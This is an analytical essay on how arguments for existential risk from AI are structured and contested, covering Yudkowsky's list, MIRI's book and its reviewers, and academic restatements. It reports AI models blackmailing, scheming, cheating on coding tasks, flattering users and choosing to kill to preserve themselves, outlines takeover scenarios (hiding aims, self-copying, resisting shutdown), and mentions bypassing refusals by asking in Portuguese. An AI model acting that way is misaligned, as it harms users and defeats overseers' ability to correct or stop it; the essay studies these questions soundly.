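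Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky is another long list, so anyone who wants to settle the dispute has 27 disagreements to work through. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traces them to three sources: how fast AI will improve, how promising it is to align systems built with current methods, and what standards the debate should follow. If that is right, agreement on the first two would resolve most of the 27.

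Eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team also gave their personal opinions on all 43 items on the list. Their summary puts 29 of the items into three groups and leaves the other 14 in between.

| How the eight responded | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over; some problems appear only in dangerous situations |
| Most disagreement | 4 | Someone must perform a "pivotal act"; worlds that survive already have a plan |
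| Most divided | 16 | Countries and companies can't cooperate to avoid building AGI; the AI's thinking will be utterly alien |

Team members often agreed with an item as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the overall risk, and they concluded that they should have scored agreement and importance separately. This problem is predictable with a list, because accepting one of 43 items may commit someone to very little, whereas someone who accepts a premise in a valid argument knows what it commits them to.

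The team sorted the answers to each item separately, which hid who gave each answer, so the results can't show whether any of the eight accepted enough items to reach Yudkowsky's conclusion. If a conclusion needs three claims and three people each reject a different one, every claim has two supporters out of three, but nobody accepts the conclusion.

The exercise still helped its participants, who came away with a list of possible research directions and a short list of questions on which their disagreements depended, such as whether AI abilities will increase smoothly. One of them later wrote that the team was working on nearly all of those directions. But on the item about how few people have noticed the danger, one team member remarked that "there's not really an argument to respond to". Three years later, Barnett and his co-authors wrote something similar about the whole case.

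### Which items the conclusion needs

Yudkowsky concludes that, on the present course, humanity has no significant chance that anybody survives. The items can be arranged in several ways, but that conclusion needs roughly these five claims:

1. AI will become able to overpower humanity.
2. Somebody will build such an AI, because people can't agree to hold off and weaker systems can't protect them from whoever goes ahead.
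3. The first serious failure will be final.
4. No method available in time will give the AI safe goals.
5. Nobody will catch the mistake by inspecting the AI, checking its proposals or setting other AIs to watch it.

Most of the other items support one of these. For instance, if AIs think in utterly alien ways, inspecting them will be harder, but inspection might fail even if they think much as people do. A critic who refutes the point about alien minds therefore weakens the fifth claim but doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky also says that reading his list can't turn somebody into a leading alignment researcher, but the danger would be no smaller if he were wrong about that.

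The DeepMind team largely accepted that AI could overpower humanity, and those who commented on the claim about the first critical try mostly agreed with it. They were much less convinced that somebody will inevitably build a dangerous AI. They were divided on whether cooperation is hopeless and whether weaker AI would help, and they mostly rejected the idea that a small group must rescue everyone with one drastic act. A reader with an hour for the list would do well to spend it on these disputed claims, or on whether any alignment method will work in time.

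The claims that no method or check will work are unusually demanding because a critic needs only one exception. Suppose there are five ways to make AI safe, each with a 90% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Christiano makes the general point that there can be many independent routes to a good outcome, just as there can be to a bad one.

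Yudkowsky could reply that the methods won't fail independently, because they share a flaw. His best candidate for this flaw is that engineers can train a system only in conditions where its mistakes don't kill them, but must then trust it in conditions where its mistakes would. If this flaw defeats every method, it should be a premise, and many of the technical items should be examples of it. Critics could then concentrate on that premise. One DeepMind researcher asked why engineers couldn't also train the system in the dangerous conditions. Christiano expects them to keep training the system as its intelligence gradually increases, so that it never has to make one drastic leap.

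A person who draws a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's near-certainty doesn't need this much structure. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. But he sees many suggestive arguments that they could, and thinks this justifies a significant effort to prevent it. Many suggestive arguments can make an outcome plausible even if nobody can say exactly how they fit together.

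### Lists that show their own gaps

Less than three months after Yudkowsky's list, Katja Grace published an outline of the basic case that also lists its gaps. Grace divides the case into three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and so the future will probably be very bad. Grace then gives 16 gaps or counterarguments, 15 sorted by the step they affect and one directed at the whole argument.

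One of them concerns the fragility of human values. Yudkowsky had argued that if a list of human values left out boredom, the resulting future might repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but AI systems trained on photographs almost never do, and Grace shows eight generated faces, all with noses. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, the errors may be small. A proponent can reply that a system may learn what people value without adopting those values as its own goals. Grace partly anticipates this reply by setting aside systems that only pretend to have the intended goals. The remaining disagreement is about how often training produces such systems.

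The objection to the whole argument is that its premises also apply to corporations. Companies pursue goals that differ from those of humanity at large, and they can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end the world. Proponents can reply that companies consist of people, or that they aren't intelligent or single-minded enough to be so dangerous. Grace accepts that there may be such a difference but wants the argument to include it, because otherwise the premises also imply that corporations will end the world.

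For each gap, Grace also describes what the world might look like if that gap mattered. If the gap about values matters, for example, people who train AI systems to share particular humans' values will mostly succeed. Readers can compare these descriptions with what happens, and proponents can say in advance which of them would change their minds. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would come to think it "overwhelmingly likely".

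Two years later, Grace and Nathan Young compiled AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). Each argument has a few premises, and nearly all are accompanied by some counterarguments and the names of people who have spoken well of the argument. Grace and Young also presented the arguments to about 570 Americans in four informal polls, asking them for the probability of catastrophe before and after. The table groups the arguments by how effectively they raised people's estimates.

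| Argument | In brief | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to choose a future that others would find catastrophic | Strongest |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up and spreads other dangerous technologies | Strongest |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | Strongest |
| Second species | AI comes to dominate humans as humans dominate other animals | Middling |
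| Competent non-aligned agents | AIs with bad goals gain the power to achieve them | Middling |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AIs decide better, so people hand the decisions over | Middling |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how these powerful systems work | Weak |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that harms everyone | Weak |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and great changes bring great risks | Weak |
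| Expert opinion | Typical experts put the risk at around 0.4% to 5% | Weakest |

The argument proponents make most often, about capable AIs with bad goals, did less well than arguments about ordinary human failings, but all the effects were small. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. An earlier poll also showed people the counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and twelve didn't change it. Including the other side's best points may make a list fairer but less persuasive.

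Grace and Young had added a dummy argument, only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One commenter suggested that it is a good argument, though not for catastrophe, so people may have rated it highly without finding it a reason to worry. The argument from expert opinion may have done badly because people's average estimate before reading anything was 24%, and someone who starts there and learns that experts say 5% or less has a good reason to lower their estimate.

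Some readers who knew the subject weren't satisfied either. AI Impacts also posted the ten arguments on LessWrong, where one reader who was worried about AI thought none of them explained that worry very well and told the compilers they weren't "done finding arguments". Another thought the counterarguments were consistently bad and offered others, such as that today's models already understand human motives well because they learn from human writing.

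AI Impacts warns in a footnote that the ten arguments often don't use independent evidence or describe separate scenarios. Three of them (second species, non-aligned agents and inferiority) describe AIs that are more capable than people and end up in charge. Someone who thinks the case is cumulative can't count those as three separate reasons, and a critic who answers one may have answered much of the other two.

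### What it costs to answer

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and then watched a television debate with Silvio Berlusconi. The remark became known as Brandolini's law, though nobody had measured the factor of ten.

A debater can make more points than an opponent has time to answer and then treat the unanswered ones as won. Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist who campaigned for the teaching of evolution, called this tactic the "Gish gallop" in 1994, after the creationist Duane Gish.

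In a hypothetical case, a proponent spends 10 minutes writing each of 40 claims, or 6 hours and 40 minutes in total. A critic who takes an hour to answer each claim carefully needs 40 hours. But the time needed depends on how the claims fit together. If the conclusion requires all 40, the critic could finish in an hour, because refuting one is enough. If the proponent marks nothing, the critic may spend all 40 hours and then hear that other reasons mattered most. If the proponent takes a few minutes to mark eight claims as the ones that matter, the critic needs at most eight hours.

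Yudkowsky's list isn't a Gish gallop, because he wrote it for readers who could take as long as they liked, and he plainly believed every item. But a supporter could turn it into one by answering each refutation with another item from the list.

Critics can also raise objections that take much longer to answer than to make, and they can do it with far fewer words. "Just unplug it" takes about ten seconds to type. To answer it properly, a proponent has to explain why an AI might hide its aims until it was hard to stop, how it might copy itself to other computers, why a company that depended on it would hesitate to shut it down, and why switching off one system wouldn't stop the rest. If that takes two hours, the answer takes 720 times as long as the objection, compared with only six times for the list of 40 claims.

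This objection is common even among people who work on AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". A proponent who refuses to answer the objection because it is short would be ignoring about a third of the experts surveyed.

How hard a claim is to check doesn't show whether it is true. Pierre de Fermat thought that 4,294,967,297 was prime, meaning that no smaller number except 1 divides it. About a century later, Leonhard Euler found that it is divisible by 641. He also showed that 2,147,483,647 is prime. Both claims take seconds to write down, but it took a great mathematician to settle them. Brandolini's law applies to claims already known to be nonsense, so critics can't use it to show that the case for AI risk is nonsense, and proponents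 can't use it to dismiss a glib objection. Either side can use it to ask the other which points matter most.

### When it is fair to say "read more"

Proponents defend long texts by appealing to inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion. Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea in 2007, suggested that people expect short explanations because their distant ancestors lived in small bands where everybody knew much the same things. A modern specialist may have to explain ten new ideas before the interesting one makes sense, and a listener who hears only the interesting one will think it absurd.

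Suppose an argument has ten steps and a listener has a 90% chance of following each. The chance that they follow all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about two listeners in three will get lost even if every step is correct. The same arithmetic should worry the speaker, though. If each of the ten steps has a 90% chance of being correct, and the chances are independent, the whole argument has only a 35% chance of being free of error. A long chain of reasoning explains why sensible people might fail to see that a conclusion is true, and it also gives them a reason to doubt it.

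Field's survey suggests that many experts lack some of the steps. On instrumental convergence, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard the name. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). It also doesn't show that learning the idea made them worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about AI or technology in general, and their opinions barely changed. Five minutes may have been too short to explain the missing steps. Participants may also have understood the passage and disagreed with it, which proponents can't find out if they always assume that people haven't understood.

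Critics call this habit the "courtier's reply", a response that tells people to read more without answering their objections. The term comes from the biologist PZ Myers, who in 2006 was defending Richard Dawkins against reviewers who said he hadn't read enough theology to reject God. Myers borrowed the tale of the emperor's new clothes and imagined a courtier scolding Dawkins for doubting the clothes without having studied the learned works on the emperor's boots and hat.

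Critics can fairly object to getting a list of reasons in place of one argument when they doubt something that the whole literature takes for granted. Somebody who doubts that AIs will pursue goals of their own learns little from a hundred papers on how to correct such goals. The objection is also fair when the reading has no end, because nobody has to finish such a list before doubting the conclusion. AI Impacts describes its *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) as incomplete, and one of the entries is a series of conversations among eight people.

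The charge is unfair when a text answers the critic's specific objection. Grace admits to not having read some writings that may already fill some of the 16 gaps, and someone who points to the right one is helping. A critic who says that AI can't be dangerous because it doesn't hate anyone has missed the point of instrumental convergence, and a proponent can fairly send them to a page on it. But the proponent should be able to say which page and give its main point in a sentence or two, since someone who can't may not have understood it either.

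## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and how reviewers restated it

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for people who would never read a list of 43 lethalities. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), the book became a New York Times bestseller. In MIRI's *Resources for Introduction*, part of a large online supplement, they explain that they wrote the book "to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument". If it does, careful reviewers should have found roughly the same argument in it.

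The book's title shortens a more careful claim, which Kraus (2025) quotes in full in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The claim is that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

Much of their case is about those techniques. Gradient descent, not an engineer, sets the billions of numbers inside a modern AI, so the authors call AIs "grown, not crafted". Nobody can tell from the finished numbers how the system will behave, just as parents can't tell their baby's character from its DNA. The authors argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, at least in the sense that a chess program wants to win. They expect these wants to be strange, and rely on the same analogy with evolution that Erhardt uses.

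*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans and would beat them as easily as a modern army would beat a cavalry regiment from 1825. It compares the engineering problem to space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch, to nuclear reactors, where events can move faster than operators can respond, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for weaknesses. It calls for an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence. The book makes much of its case through parables, and the second of its three parts is a story about an AI named Sable that secretly copies itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world.

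MIRI also offers the argument without parables. *The Problem* has five headings: AI won't stop at human level, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, these will very likely be the wrong goals, such a system would be lethal, and governments can still prevent it. *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* covers the same points in about 750 words. When MIRI reposted *The Problem* on LessWrong a month before the book came out, it explained that it had written the text independently and expected it to stay useful because the book "is long and costs money". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively. That figure requires each "very likely" to mean more than 90%, a difficulty that Bensinger's strong defaults also had.

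### The argument as reviewers found it

Kelsey Piper agrees with about half of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she lists three premises that the book argues for at length: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it will almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. She also finds two premises that the book barely argues for: nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals, and it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. She finds it exasperating to have to "reconstruct half its argument".

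Kraus, writing for the legal website Lawfare, identifies three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The third comes from the Sable story. At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds this implausible in a world with such capable AI, and the European Union already had an AI law in force when the book came out.

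The blogger Bentham's Bulldog turned the argument into five stages, each with a probability. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he gives a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training will leave them dangerously misaligned, 30% that better methods will then fail too, 40% that people won't shut the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI will be able to kill or disempower everyone:

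0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

He calls this 2.6% optimistic by the standards of people who have studied the subject, and still thinks it outrageously high.

| Claim | The Argument | Kraus | Bentham's Bulldog | MIRI's *The Problem* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People will build a superintelligence | Not a premise | Not in dispute | 90% | Argued |
| It will pursue long-term goals | Barely argued | Argued, from chess programs | Part of the first stage | Argued at length |
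| Present training will give it deadly goals | Argued, but not proved | Open question | 30% | Argued at length |
| Better methods won't arrive in time | Argued, but not proved | Open question | 30% | Argued |
| It will be able to kill everyone | Argued, and probably true | Open question | 80% | Argued |
| Waiting for warnings won't save people | Barely argued | Open question | 40% | Argued briefly |

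All the reviewers discuss whether the AI's goals would be deadly and whether it could win, and they can disagree about these claims without first asking which text to read. Critics in 2023 would have welcomed that. But the reviewers divide the argument differently and disagree about which parts the authors have defended. Piper thinks the authors nearly skip the claim about long-term goals, while Kraus summarises an argument for it. The first row isn't a premise of the title, because the title begins with "if".

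In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accuses Bentham's Bulldog of committing the multiple-stage fallacy in his five-stage estimate, even though the probabilities are conditional. The third probability applies only if ordinary training has failed, and the fourth only if better methods have failed too. Yet one of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism at the third stage is that reinforcement learning can shape an AI's drives, and that is the kind of training that is supposed to have failed already. Harms suggests merging the two alignment stages, each given a 70% chance of success, into one with a 91% chance. The overall estimate would stay the same, but someone who readily says 70% twice might hesitate to say 91%.

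### What the title claims

The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is limited to present conditions, though the book's title omits that limit. Similarly, an engineer who says that a bridge will collapse if anyone drives a lorry over it means the bridge as it stands. The warning is a good reason to keep lorries off until somebody strengthens the bridge, but it doesn't imply that a bridge can never carry a lorry.

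MIRI makes the claim both with and without a qualification about methods. Near its start, *The Problem* predicts extinction if researchers build artificial superintelligence (ASI) with anything like current understanding or methods. Its last part opens with "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies." The *Briefing* uses the slogan without any mention of methods. MIRI doesn't believe the unqualified claim, since it thinks safe designs are possible in principle and wants a halt only until people can align such systems.

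Leaving out the limit does no harm when readers know about it. It becomes equivocation when an argument needs the limited claim at one step and the unlimited claim at the next:

> If anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies.
> Somebody will build one unless governments prevent it.
> So everyone will die unless governments prevent it.

The book's evidence supports the first line only for superintelligence built with roughly present techniques, but the second line covers superintelligence built by any method. To make the argument valid again, a proponent has to claim that somebody will build superintelligence *with techniques like today's*. Harms lists this claim as a separate thesis of the book and calls it only plausible. In the same reply, he also finds it plausible that AI research will go through several fundamental changes before superintelligence arrives. The bigger those changes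 are, the less the limited thesis applies to the system somebody eventually builds.

The difference also affects the numbers. The 2.6% from Bentham's Bulldog allows for the chance that nobody builds such an AI, that researchers find better methods, and that a near miss makes people stop. None of these counts against a claim about what happens if somebody goes ahead with today's methods. Only two of his stages bear on that claim:

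0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

This is rough, because he chose the 80% for a world in which every other safeguard had failed, and he counts disempowerment as well as death. If the better methods he hopes for are still "remotely like" today's, the figure falls to about 7%. Neither is close to certainty, but a critic who assigns 2.6% to one version of the claim may assign nearly ten times as much to another.

Harms offered a third reading of the title in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk*. In this reading, "it" means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier answered in the comments that such a system could take over the world by definition, but she doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could, because a takeover might need biological experiments that take a long time however clever the planner is. Harms's reading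 makes the title nearly a truism, and the dispute becomes whether people are about to build such a system.

Collier also questioned how much the techniques matter to Yudkowsky and Soares. They cite the fact that engineers grow AIs as evidence that AIs will have alien values. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to craft AIs by hand, because he thought then that a system's values would change drastically as it improved itself. If he still thinks so, a new training method would hardly reassure him, and his position is closer to the unqualified title than to the qualified thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares could settle this by saying what kind of new technique the thesis would no longer cover.

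The word "will" causes a similar problem. A sympathetic *Book Review* on LessWrong amends the title to "everyone (probably) dies", and AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the "default outcome". Collier says she would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die, but the authors set out to show that no current plan can work.

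Harms replies that the authors argue for a claim about the world, not about how confident readers should be. He calls the book a short introduction and thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as the authors has made a mistake. He says their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. This is sensible advice, but it means the book doesn't contain the authors' full grounds for confidence, so a critic could refute everything in it without addressing those grounds.

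### Whether the authors need a sudden jump

Collier worries about superintelligence herself, but she complained in Asterisk of "premises that aren't fully explained". Her main example is fast takeoff, a rapid rise from subhuman to superhuman ability at most intellectual tasks. She thinks the book's conclusion depends on fast takeoff, but she found two sentences about it in the introduction and no defence of it. The book says that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argued that engineers will have more than one if AI improves gradually.

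Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Harms agreed, and pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately kept Sable from improving itself much until after humanity had lost control. He compared the situation to astronomers noticing an asteroid late, when experience with spacecraft helps but there is still only one chance to deflect it.

In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording but held that the authors still need "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable, the AI in the book's story, and earlier systems. Otherwise, what engineers learned from containing those systems would help them contain Sable. In the story, the "clever tricks" that worked before simply stop working, which Collier called "a parable, not an argument".

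Another commenter replied with evidence from the book. Companies had trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users were still getting past the refusals by asking in Portuguese. The commenter argued that safeguards have failed unexpectedly many times, so we have no reason to expect the next ones to hold. Collier found this more compelling than the argument she had read in the book. She answered that supervision has also worked many times, so the record justifies great care but doesn't prove that failure is inevitable.

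The asteroid example shows that a test can be final even when people have practised for it. The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also requires that the practice will be inadequate, which the example doesn't show. Christiano had already separated those two claims in 2022. Kraus and Piper also thought that the book relies on a sudden jump without defending it, while Harms praised Bentham's Bulldog for seeing that it doesn't need one. A numbered list of premises would have let readers quickly check whether the argument needs a sudden jump. Without one, they still disagreed after a review, a rebuttal and a long comment thread.

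### Whether a capable AI must want things

Piper thinks most intelligent disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether AI will have long-term goals. In her view, most people imagine building a much better ChatGPT that helps cure cancer and has no plans of its own, rather than a hostile superintelligence they would then have to outwit. Unless Yudkowsky and Soares can show that nobody can build that better ChatGPT, she says, their proof that a hostile superintelligence would win doesn't mean much.

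Bensinger admitted in 2023 that he knew of no good text giving MIRI's reasons for this premise. *The Problem* now has a section on them. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Long projects keep running into obstacles, so a system that finishes one must be good at finding ways around them and must keep trying. For such a system, a person who tries to switch it off is another obstacle. MIRI adds that the people who find ChatGPT lacking in goals also find it bad at long tasks, and thinks both are signs of the same deficiency.

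This argument makes it hard to deny that an AI would persist within a task, but it is weaker on what the AI would do afterwards. Movers will find a way round a closed road and a broken lift, but they go home once the furniture has arrived. MIRI's example, the chess program Stockfish, plays relentlessly to win without trying to arrange more games or to stop anyone from closing the program. MIRI could answer that Stockfish's calculations cover only the board, whereas a superintelligence's would include its off switch. That explains why a superintelligence could resist being switched off. To show that it would, MIRI also needs to show that switching it off could prevent it from reaching its goal, and that its makers had failed to set limits on the task.

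When Bentham's Bulldog suggested that people might use superintelligent "oracles", which only answer questions, to help with alignment, Harms replied that an oracle is also a kind of agent and will kill people if they make it too smart. This restates the premise. He then gave a better answer, that companies are making chatbots more agentic all the time. Piper accepts this answer and writes that companies want "AI employees" who can act independently. But it concerns what companies are choosing to do. If they could choose otherwise, a law might allow oracles and forbid AI employees, so legislators have a reason to ask MIRI for the stronger argument.

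### The charge of unfalsifiability

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for testable predictions about weaker AI systems, not for an actual unfriendly superintelligence. In the book's chapter on why AIs will have the wrong goals, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI named Mink, but found almost no research on real AIs.

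They found the evidence in the online supplement, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
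- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this behaviour is just what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that it is all human, and rare. They are probably right that antisemitism and flattery aren't alien, but their own example of a human motive is Hitler's, which would not be reassuring in a system more capable than people.

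The essay also makes two inconsistent charges. Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, yet they say it would most naturally predict that people will catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory predicts that, it is falsifiable, and the lack of such discoveries is evidence against it.

A better version of the complaint is that the authors count bad behaviour in their favour but call today's chatbots "noisy sources of evidence" when the behaviour is good, because companies have trained them to seem friendly. Suppose their theory gives an 80% chance that incidents like the six will occur by 2025, and a rival theory gives 40%. Finding the incidents doubles the odds in favour of the authors' theory. Finding none would have cut the odds to a third, because the theories gave that result chances of 20% and 60%. The two effects needn't be equally large,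 but anyone who counts the incidents as support must accept that their absence would have been evidence against the theory. The authors are right to discount an AI's statement that it is friendly, but they have less reason to discount good conduct by systems that have had real chances to misbehave.

Defenders can fairly reply that the problem affects both sides. Suppose two climbers disagree about whether a rope will hold 90 kilograms, but both expect it to hold 70. A test at 70 can't settle the matter, and neither climber can accuse the other of avoiding one that would. Similarly, a critic who expects powerful, goal-directed AI to stay safe may predict much the same behaviour from today's systems as Yudkowsky does. To test their disagreement, the two sides need to find a prediction on which they differ about systems stronger than today's but weaker than the ones in dispute.

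Harms supplies something like one. He expects AIs to show signs of gathering power and avoiding shutdown in small, local ways before they think about taking over. He also expects their first spontaneous thoughts of takeover to sound benevolent, such as a wish to reach and help more people. Researchers can look for both, but Harms would still have to say how often they should appear, in which systems and by when, and what he would conclude if researchers found neither. Barnett and colleagues should do the same for their claim that companies will keep making AIs safer by finding and patching problems, as they say happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

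### What belongs in the supplement

The supplement has a page for each chapter, with answers to common questions and longer discussions. MIRI doesn't expect anyone to read it from end to end. Each page also lists questions the book already covers. According to MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5*, for example, the book explains why an AI would have a motive to wipe people out and why it wouldn't keep them as trading partners. This is a good way to handle objections, because readers have different objections and few need all the answers.

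Putting material in the supplement works less well when it is part of the main argument. Barnett and colleagues had to go there for evidence from real systems. Piper looked there for missing steps and says she usually found them, but points out that even fewer people will check the supplement than will finish the book. Bentham's Bulldog criticised the authors for relying on the analogy with evolution, and Harms replied by pointing to a passage in the supplement that doesn't mention it. In that passage, an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to care about red barns, but it might equally care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, since any of these would get the barn painted. The passage refers readers back to the book's fourth chapter for more. A commenter under *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* suspected that the authors had "misplaced their actual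 arguments".

The authors describe the supplement as background and details that weren't essential to the book. A critic can test this by asking how the conclusion would change if a passage in the supplement were wrong. If the authors' answer about trading with humans failed, they would have one more objection to deal with. Their case would be much weaker without evidence from real systems, or without a reason apart from evolution to expect the wrong goals, so a short version of that material belonged in the book. For those parts, critics can again complain that the argument is scattered, although they now have to search one website instead of twenty years of blog posts.

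None of this need matter to the book's main intended readers. One of them, a Spaniard of about 40 with almost no contact with the AI safety community, had tried other popular books without finding "a simple and clear argument" for Yudkowsky's view. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, his first post on LessWrong, he writes that this book mostly gave him one. Another reader had hoped for a clear explanation of why experts are so worried, but reports in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book didn't provide it. Parables are good for readers like the first, who wanted to understand what Yudkowsky believes, but the five headings of *The Problem* are more useful to a critic who wants to know which claims the conclusion depends on.

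*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also gave the public and its critics a fixed, dated text to quote. It doesn't represent proponents who reject its certainty, and Asterisk reports that most AI safety researchers have important disagreements with MIRI. Even those closest to the argument don't treat the book as the definitive statement of MIRI's own view. Harms traces the authors' confidence to years of work outside the book, and Collier sends readers to Yudkowsky's old blog posts for "the real argument". The authors could still make the book much easier to assess by adding a one-page list of its premises to the supplement, with the limit on techniques stated in each premise that needs it and a link to the evidence.

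## Academic restatements of the case for risk and the case against it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't include a one-page list of its premises, but such lists already existed for other versions of the argument. In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung published one in the journal *AI & Society*, with five premises and the conclusion that humanity will permanently lose the power to determine its own future by 2100.

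Dung thought the lack of such a text had harmed the debate on both sides. He had drawn on blog posts, forums and think-tank reports himself, but found that their arguments often weren't explicit enough to convince a critical reader. Critics had no clear target and little reason to look for one, because an academic career doesn't reward careful replies to blog posts. Dung thought the average quality of their criticism was low as a result.

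His premises, in paraphrase and with "by 2100" understood throughout:

1. Humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI, somebody will build it.
3. If somebody builds such AI, somebody will build a misaligned one.
4. If somebody builds a misaligned one, such an AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such an AI tries, it will succeed.

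The argument is valid, since each premise starts from the claim the previous one established. Most of the difficulty is in the word "capable". Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity if it would succeed whenever it tried, just as Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating an ordinary chess player even if he chooses to lose. On that definition the fifth premise can't be false, and Dung counts only the other four as substantive. A critic who expects people to defeat a hostile AI should therefore deny the first premise, although the fifth looks like the natural target.

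Dung thinks an AI could be capable enough if it surpassed people in a few fields that bring power, such as research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. He doesn't rely on superintelligence or a sudden jump. Anyone with the computing power to train such a system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. He supports the second premise by citing commercial incentives and the difficulty of getting everybody to hold back. For the third, he argues that alignment is hard and that many developers may build powerful AI, so one careful developer isn't enough. He bases the fourth on instrumental convergence.

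Dung states his first premise and his conclusion without qualification, but his support for them is weaker than that wording suggests. He admits that his forecast of AI progress is tentative and that a nuclear war could stop that progress, and he asks readers to give the first premise a "significant probability". He deals with this mismatch by inviting readers to put their own probabilities on the premises, which gives a minimum for the risk, as Carlsmith's figures do.

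Readers who accept the invitation need to be careful with the word "if". Suppose someone thinks the first premise is 20% likely, and that if humanity could build such AI, there would be an even chance of somebody doing so. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Read that way, the second premise is 90% likely, mostly because the first is probably false:

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

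Multiplying 20% by 90% gives 18%, but this person thinks there is only a 10% chance that somebody builds the AI. To get the right answer, they have to multiply by the 50%.

### Four ways to survive

Critics often call an argument like Dung's speculative. In *AI Survival Stories*, published in the journal Philosophy of AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that optimism is speculative too. They reduce the case for risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, and they describe four ways that could happen.

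| Survival story | What happens | Premise that fails | Main difficulty, according to the three philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | First | AI keeps improving, and millions of AIs at human level might be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | First | The whole world must agree, while each country and company gains by carrying on |
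| Alignment | AIs have no wish to destroy people | Second | AIs and people will compete for resources and for control |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous AIs | Second | Fallible people and tools must achieve near-perfect safety for thousands of years |

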